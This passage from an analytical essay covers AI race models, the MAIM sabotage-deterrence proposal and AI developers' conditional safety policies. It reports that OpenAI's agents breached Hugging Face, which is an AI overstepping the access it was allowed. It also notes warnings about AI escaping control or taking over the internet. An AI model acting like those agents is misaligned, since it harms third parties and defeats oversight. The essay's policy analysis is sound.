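With *g* = 0.5 and *a* − *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 5 percent per unit of time. If the unit is a year, this rate gives about a 39 percent chance of disaster over ten years, so these firms would accept a very large risk before they preferred to slow down. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider harm would be easier to restrain. Faster safety work also makes restraint easier, because pacing then slows growth less. With *g* = 0.9, for example, the cut-off falls to 1 percent.

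Even if both firms prefer to pace together, they may not do it. Pacing is guaranteed only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, and racing is not. If racing is also an equilibrium, the firms may get stuck in a race that neither wants. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cut-off for these conditions, at (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 15 percent if *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2.

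| Effective hazard | Equilibrium among these two patterns |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Racing only |
| **5% to 15%** | Either racing or pacing |
| **Above 15%** | Pacing only |

The upper cut-off is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses the growth from its own progress but doesn't benefit from a slower rival. If it is ahead, though, slowing down reduces the danger, because the most advanced firm sets the risk for both. Above 15 percent, this reduction is enough reason for a leader to slow down for a while even if its rival never will. Tan's model has no such effect, because waiting doesn't change the danger there.

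Pacing also depends on the starting point. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### Threatening to race again

Between the two cut-offs, the threat of a new race can hold an agreement together. Both firms pace, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms always prefer pacing together to racing together. The threat is credible because, up to that level of hazard, racing is the best response to a rival that races. At higher levels, a firm that was ahead might do better to slow down than to carry out the threat.

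Each firm threatens to create a shared danger to deter the other from being careless, whereas Schelling's boat-rocker made such a threat to get his way. The threat works only because the firms are not yet racing. The countries in Tan's model already expect each other to deploy as soon as they can, so they have nothing left to threaten.

Abraham and colleagues get a similar result when the countries in their model choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings good returns along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If AGI may arrive in the next round, a country that cheats has less future income to lose.

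### A rival that exploits caution

A leader's restraint gives its follower a chance to catch up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. It can race, or it can match the speed of safety work while its rival closes the gap at full speed. The leader's expected profits depend on what the rival does once the two are level:

| What the firms do | Leader's expected profits (as a multiple of its initial profit rate) |
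|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows, and both pace once they are level | 0.370 |
| The leader slows, but both race once they are level | 0.340 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the figures for the two cases that end in a race, and their equations imply the 0.370. The leader gives up its advantage whenever it slows down, so it slows down only if it expects the rival to pace afterwards. The follower can catch up safely because the leader's caution protects them both. It even has a reason to hurry, since a slow follower would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

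In Roussel and colleagues' model, the weaker country doesn't stop racing once it catches up. Suppose the stronger country would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike. If a catastrophe would be about 1.4 to 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good, their formulas imply that the stronger country pauses while the weaker one races, raising the weaker country's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The stronger country pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely and more to lose from a catastrophe.

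### Why hidden progress hurts

A firm can't respond to a race it doesn't know about. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and release them after a fixed delay. Before release, the new models are hidden from the rival, earn no profits, and pose no danger. A firm that secretly races throughout the delay builds a lead before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too.

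The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the danger. The figures below follow from Fudenberg and Koh's equations. They are calculated with *g*, *a* and *b* as before, a constant hazard above the safety threshold, and firms that discount future profits at 20 percent per unit of time.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which both firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 4% | They can't, however short the delay |
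| 6% | 0.7 units of time |
| 10% | 4.1 units |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 6 percent allows about eight months of secrecy, and a hazard of 10 percent allows about four years. When progress is hidden, racing also remains a possible outcome at every level of danger. Firms that want to pace could gain by revealing their internal progress early. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI-testing research group METR, track that progress from inside the company.

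This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once. A team that learns its rival is close can cut corners, but it can't promise to slow down if the rival does. When firms can keep responding to each other, expecting that rivals will notice discourages them from speeding up.

Tan finds that information about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can take its time over safety, but near the end of the race, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

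Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that the value of information also depends on trust. In their model, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or never. Better detection can then make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

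The crazy type behaves much like the rival in Tan's model. So when neither firm trusts the other to stop, Fudenberg and Koh reach a conclusion close to Tan's, although their equations treat the catastrophe quite differently.

### What would decide between them

The clearest test would be whether a serious competitor ever gives up a lead or a profit because of the shared danger. Tan points out that the American and Chinese efforts sped up in 2024 and 2025, as experts were warning more loudly about extinction. That fits his model, but it also fits Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms race if the hazard is low and may race at intermediate levels even though both would prefer to pace. A competitor that slowed down after seeing good evidence that its rival had slowed down would be hard to explain with Tan's model.

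Tan's trigger also depends on the value of second place. If the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, the trigger becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*). With *I* = 1 and *p* = 0.8, a share of 40 percent raises the trigger from 1.25 to 6.25, and an equal split removes the incentive to be first. If useful technologies spread as slowly as Jeffrey Ding argues, coming second may be worth a good deal even without an agreement. Tan calculates that when *D* is 100, the follower's share must be about 49 percent for the two countries to wait as long as would be best for both together. A penalty of 2*D* for deploying an unsafe AI would have the same effect, but he admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the loss from global ruin.

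Fudenberg and Koh's optimism depends on safety work continuing at the same speed while capabilities slow down. If researchers can learn how to control a powerful model only by building one, slowing capabilities would also slow safety work, and pacing would help much less. The source of the danger also matters, because a leader's caution protects everyone if only the most advanced system could cause the catastrophe, but not if a weaker competitor's careless system could too.

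Both models have only two players, and more players would probably be harder to restrain. Tan expects his cancellation to hold with any number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when firms divide their resources between speed and safety, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes an eventual AGI more dangerous. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

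## States threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects

In the race models, a country that fears its rival can only speed up or slow down, but a real government could also attack the rival's project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would discourage their rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

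Others had already suggested attacking data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international halt to frontier AI, with members willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky wanted to enforce an agreement, whereas MAIM, at least in its simplest form, is supposed to work between rivals that don't have one.

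### Who threatens whom, and with what

The United States and China would each threaten the other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would be in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, has the same reason.

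Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that suspected a rival of attempting this would start with espionage, then secretly spoil the rival's training runs. It would next move to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival could back down at any step.

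Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also avoid fortifying them in ways that suggested they were preparing a bid for dominance. Inspections would eventually replace some of the spying.

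Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because the attack comes before the feared event rather than in retaliation for it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### A usable threat and a gamble on war

A country could ruin a rival's training run with a cyberattack without ruining itself, so its threat to do so is fairly easy to believe. MIRI classes this as deterrence by denial, in which the rival holds back because it expects to fail. Such a threat is ordinary deterrence and doesn't need Schelling's solution to the credibility problem.

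A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres is different because it might start a nuclear war. Suppose a state would lose 40 if its rival gained dominance and 100 in a nuclear war. The numbers here are invented:

| Response | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of nuclear war | Average loss if the project has a 50% chance of bringing dominance | Average loss if that chance is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
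| Do nothing | 0% | 0% | 20 | 38 |
| Cyberattack | 20% | 0.1% | 16.1 | 30.5 |
| Missile strike | 70% | 20% | 24.8 | 29.1 |

The cyberattack is better than doing nothing in both cases. The missile strike is the best choice only if the state thinks the chance of dominance is above about 89 percent. At 50 percent, the strike is worse than doing nothing, so a rival that knew this would not believe the threat.

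A state could still use the danger of war as leverage by taking smaller steps that might lead to war, and this is the part of MAIM that amounts to brinkmanship. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The risk is greater with missiles. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that China apparently can't fire long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognize as non-nuclear.

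Secrecy is more useful for sabotage than for brinkmanship. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, since a developer that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Their argument holds for deterrence by denial, but a government that doesn't know who is attacking it can't tell whose demands to meet, or whether meeting them would end the attacks.

### How much could a rival see?

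In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that a state would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project.

Governments can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to detect. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. The work is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying could also make matters worse, because an agent who can monitor a project can steal from it.

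Arnold worries that American officials could misjudge China's AI progress in either direction. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They add that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn a great deal, and that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, according to most forecasts. In time, governments could verify where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres.

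MIRI argues that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Lax security may let states learn enough without inspections for a while, but security could tighten once governments take the race seriously.

In the invented example, a missile strike requires near certainty, so a state with poor intelligence would hardly ever launch one. But a cyberattack beats doing nothing once the chance of dominance passes about 1 percent, so the same state might sabotage many harmless projects. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM didn't create the uncertainty, but a policy of sabotage gives governments more occasions to act on uncertain information.

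### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

A developer whose training run has been spoiled can restart from the last good copy. MIRI also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that successfully attacked Iran's centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly.

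Physical attacks could do more damage, but Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

RAND analyst Michael Mazarr and two colleagues raised a deeper problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its AI programme. Defying the threat would, at worst, lead to about the same loss, so the state may as well continue its programme.

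Deterrence by denial requires very reliable sabotage when success is worth far more than the project costs. If a project costs 1 and success is worth 100, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 1 percent, so sabotage would have to stop the project more than 99 times in 100 to deter it. If sabotage is less reliable, the saboteur has to add further punishment, which moves the threat from ordinary deterrence towards brinkmanship.

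Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if other states reserved their worst threats for a recursion. If it pressed on through several rounds of sabotage, other governments would know its intentions. They also think sabotage could do more than MIRI expects, because data centres are large and hot, which makes them hard to put underground, and a state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

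This is a good case for using sabotage to buy time, which is all its proponents want from it until governments can agree on something more stable. It is a weaker case for deterrence, since a state that expects sabotage only to delay its AI project has little reason not to start one.

### When should a state act?

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI research advances gradually. A state could hand over slightly more of its research to machines each month without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to strike. MIRI adds that rivals who wait until research is automated would be reacting very late. But an earlier limit would restrict a lot of harmless work, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research.

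Hendrycks and Khoja think a large fleet of AIs building the next generation by themselves would be recognizable enough to serve as a red line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but it is more cautious than it would be if there were no such risk.

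In both examples, the government has an obvious cautious choice, which is to leave the power grid alone or keep its aircraft at home. An AI developer has no equivalent short of giving up frontier research, because its normal work brings it closer to the line every month. A vague threat might therefore deter a sudden leap without slowing gradual progress towards the line. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres. Outsiders could monitor those more easily, but the countries involved would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

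### The danger of a first move

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing what they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this might lead to war. A government that thinks its rival is about to attack its AI projects may attack first, and the rival, expecting this, has a reason to attack even sooner.

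The nuclear comparison suggests that this danger would be greatest near the end of a race. Unlike a surprise attack on Wohlstetter's exposed bombers, destroying a data centre doesn't normally prevent retaliation, because the victim keeps its missiles and hackers elsewhere and can sabotage the attacker's projects in return. But Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to block the attack. Its rivals would therefore feel pressure to strike before it got that far.

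Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have these incentives anyway. A country such as Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project by lesser means. In their view, agreed steps and regular talks make an attack less likely to come as a surprise, while secret and heavily protected projects would cause panic.

Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War.

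The two camps disagree mainly about how superintelligence would arrive. If one state could jump ahead within months, protecting its data centres might let it dominate everyone else. Mazarr expects many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others, so no single step would justify the risk of an attack. His plan is safer if he is right, but if he is wrong, it leaves other states without a way to stop one that has pulled ahead.

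### Would China attack, and would America back down?

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, it will sabotage American AI enough to cause at least six months' delay | About 60% |
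| If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will work as described. Lowering each estimate by ten points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten points gives 39 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each part seems more likely than not.

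Each claim is open to doubt. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, warns that leaders may act on what they fear, whether or not it is technically possible.

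Wildeford and Delaney think that instead of resorting to sabotage, China could probably steal an American model, which would keep it close behind at much less risk. American politicians might refuse a sensible settlement because it looked like giving in to blackmail.

### Selling a promise to stop

A state close to powerful AI might offer to stop in exchange for concessions, as some states able to build nuclear weapons have done. Its threat to continue would be easy to believe because it wants to continue anyway.

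It would be much harder to convince other states to believe the promise. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often identical, so checking a promise would require access to a country's military and commercial secrets.

Suppose a rival would lose 10 if the state's AI project succeeded, and the chance of success is 60 percent without a deal. If an unverifiable deal lowers the chance only to 50 percent, the rival should pay at most 1. Reliable inspections that lowered it to 10 percent would make the deal worth 5. Even then, the state would keep its researchers and existing models and could start again, so the rival would be wise to pay in instalments.

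The state could instead promise not to abuse the power it gains from finishing the project. Delaney suggests that the United States might train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. It might also train the AI to block attempts to build a version without that rule. He doubts that any such promise would bind a country that had become too strong for others to punish.

In return for slowing its AI projects, a threatened state would most likely want the other side to restrain its own. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. That offer would also give Washington the assurance that a threat of sabotage needs to work, because Washington would have little reason to stop if Beijing meant to keep racing. Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest bargain, in which leading states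 and companies would agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware. Inspectors could check that without establishing that all progress had stopped.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

No government is known to have adopted MAIM. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects, and neither is known to have offered to stop in exchange for concessions. Mazarr judged that neither seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

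Intelligence agencies and cyber commands may still be preparing for sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja regard as part of these agencies' normal work. But preparations can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

In public, the US and China set up ways to talk about AI in 2026. They agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, they agreed to a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote "AI".

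Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

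Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls the September measures confidence-building rather than arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. The measures fit Mazarr's plan at least as well as they fit MAIM, since both call for better communication. Trump has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is close to MAIM's starting premise, but he concluded that America should win.

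The incident channel could help if a training run failed and its owner suspected sabotage. But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government would also have to decide how much to admit, because a frank report of an accident might show its rival how advanced the project was.

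## AI developers and the risk of catastrophe as a bargaining tool

The companies that build advanced AI are closer to its dangers than any government is. In 2026, the leaders of several of these companies warned that AI might escape human control and called for everyone to slow down, while their companies kept building it. Some critics thought they were using fear to gain an advantage. Whether any of this was brinkmanship depends on whether the companies were using the danger as bargaining leverage.

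### Threats, warnings, gambles and offers

A company can threaten to create danger, warn of it, accept it to win, or offer to reduce it if others do the same. Schelling's example of the rowing boat helps to distinguish these four actions.

| What the company does | In the boat | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatens to create danger** | "I'll rock the boat until you row" | Cuts its safety testing until a rival or a government gives in |
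| **Warns of danger** | "This boat tips over easily" | Tells legislators that AI could escape human control |
| **Accepts danger in order to win** | Leans far out to catch a fish | Skips precautions to release a model first |
| **Offers conditional restraint** | "I'll sit still if you do" | Promises to slow down if its rivals do |

Creating a risk of shared catastrophe is brinkmanship only when someone uses the risk as a threat. A passenger who leans out of a boat to catch a fish may be as likely to tip it over as one who rocks it to get his way, but he would prefer the boat to stay steady. The one rocking the boat needs the danger and needs the other passenger to notice it.

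No AI developer is known to have made a brinkmanship threat in Schelling's sense, which would mean threatening to raise the risk of catastrophe until someone met its demands. A company could have made such a threat in private, but it would have good reasons not to. A government could arrest the company's executives, which it can't do to the leaders of a nuclear rival, or cut off the company's electricity. A rival company would have less reason to give in, because it would still face the danger from every other developer.

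AI developers issue warnings much more often than threats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He did not threaten to make Anthropic more dangerous if others refused a demand. But his company helps produce the danger he describes, so his warning is less detached than a scientist's would be.

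Gambling seems to best describe how the leading developers usually behave, since they keep building systems that their own leaders call dangerous. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, recounts the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also said that their staff sincerely believed AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If he is right, the companies are racing to build AI despite their own staff's fear of catastrophe.

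### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The clearest offers of conditional restraint are in the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A section called "Marginal risk" allows an exception if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards: "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

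The exception makes more sense for some dangers than for others. Suppose a model without safeguards carries a 5 percent risk of severe harm and a model with them carries 1 percent. These figures are invented:

| Source of the harm | Both models have safeguards | Only the rival's lacks them | Both lack them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who could use either model | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Each model escaping control independently | 2% | 6% | 10% |

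A terrorist who can get help from a rival's model doesn't need OpenAI's, so OpenAI's safeguards against terrorist use no longer achieve much. But if each model might escape control independently, a second careless developer adds nearly as much danger as the first. Under its own conditions, OpenAI could therefore relax its safeguards against terrorist use but not those against loss of control.

The clause could deter a rival that hopes to win customers by skipping safeguards and offering a quicker or less restricted product, because the rival has less to gain if OpenAI can follow. But OpenAI can't use the clause to threaten a greater catastrophe, because it has promised not to respond in a way that adds much risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the threat to race again restrains both firms because carrying it out would hurt both.

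The clause could also let developers race to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a company may easily persuade itself that its rivals' safeguards are worse than its own. If developers adopted the clause and applied it honestly, none of them could be the first to relax, but one careless developer outside the group would be enough to let the rest lower their safeguards to just above its level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis, judged that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" anyway.

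In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

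Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 8, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out when the company will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

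| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
| The race is close and a competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though it "would strongly consider" pausing |

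The last row describes the most dangerous situation and the one in which Anthropic has promised least. It may also be the most likely. If Anthropic had five close competitors and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being visibly careful, the chance that all five were visibly careful would be only about one in three.

The appendix gives competitors a reason to be careful, because if they show that they are, they can oblige Anthropic to be careful too. This works only if they believe Anthropic will keep its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite of the policy as a matter of trust and asks whether the company broke its earlier promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Goals may well be easier to keep, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't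 rely on them as it could on specific commitments.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which warned that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Semafor reported in February 2026 that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

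### "Someone less careful will win"

These policies rest on an argument that many people in AI have made, that if they stop, someone less careful will win. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Fudenberg and Koh trace versions of the argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen.

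The argument that a careful AI company should stay in the race can be sound. Suppose that only the winner's AI could cause a catastrophe, with a 5 percent risk if a careful company wins and 15 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 15 percent. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the average risk is 10 percent. But its presence may make both companies hurry. If the competition adds 6 percentage points to each company's risk, the average becomes 16 percent, which is higher than if the careful company had left.

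Amodei accepts part of this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy.

Tan cited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for this kind of reasoning, but they can't all run the most careful company. Each may sincerely believe theirs is, since people usually know more about their own precautions than about a competitor's. Still, a belief that supports every participant's decision to race deserves some suspicion.

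Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points to a different weakness in the argument about China. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted, more than demonstrated, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. It is unclear how large a lead would have to be to matter, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

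### The campaign to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent such a pause. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and government power to block releases.

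Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. It listed 1,171 signatories at the time, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the number later passed 1,300. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

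OpenAI supported the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its model training because its agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what other companies did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers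 used it well. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", replied that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told them to do it and stop asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

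On November 30 Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing. The speed limit might require waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends rules in its own favor, for instance to keep out competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

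Sacks is right that a company can slow its own work, as Amodei concedes in his first step. But the signatories of the July letter worried about what competitors would do next, which no company can control alone. Liability also does little to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay damages greater than its worth, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to sue.

### Coordination or advantage?

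Some people who don't oppose regulation also suspect that Anthropic is seeking an advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It was also telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

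Anthropic's other positions would also hold back competitors. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was absent from an industry letter supporting models that anyone can download, and that Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on China. He said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a fair selling point, but a company protecting its lead would want the same thing.

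Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic is sincere. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, although no law requires it. When Amodei published his November proposals, the company also delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking, and he said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a finished product costs money and gives competitors time to catch up.

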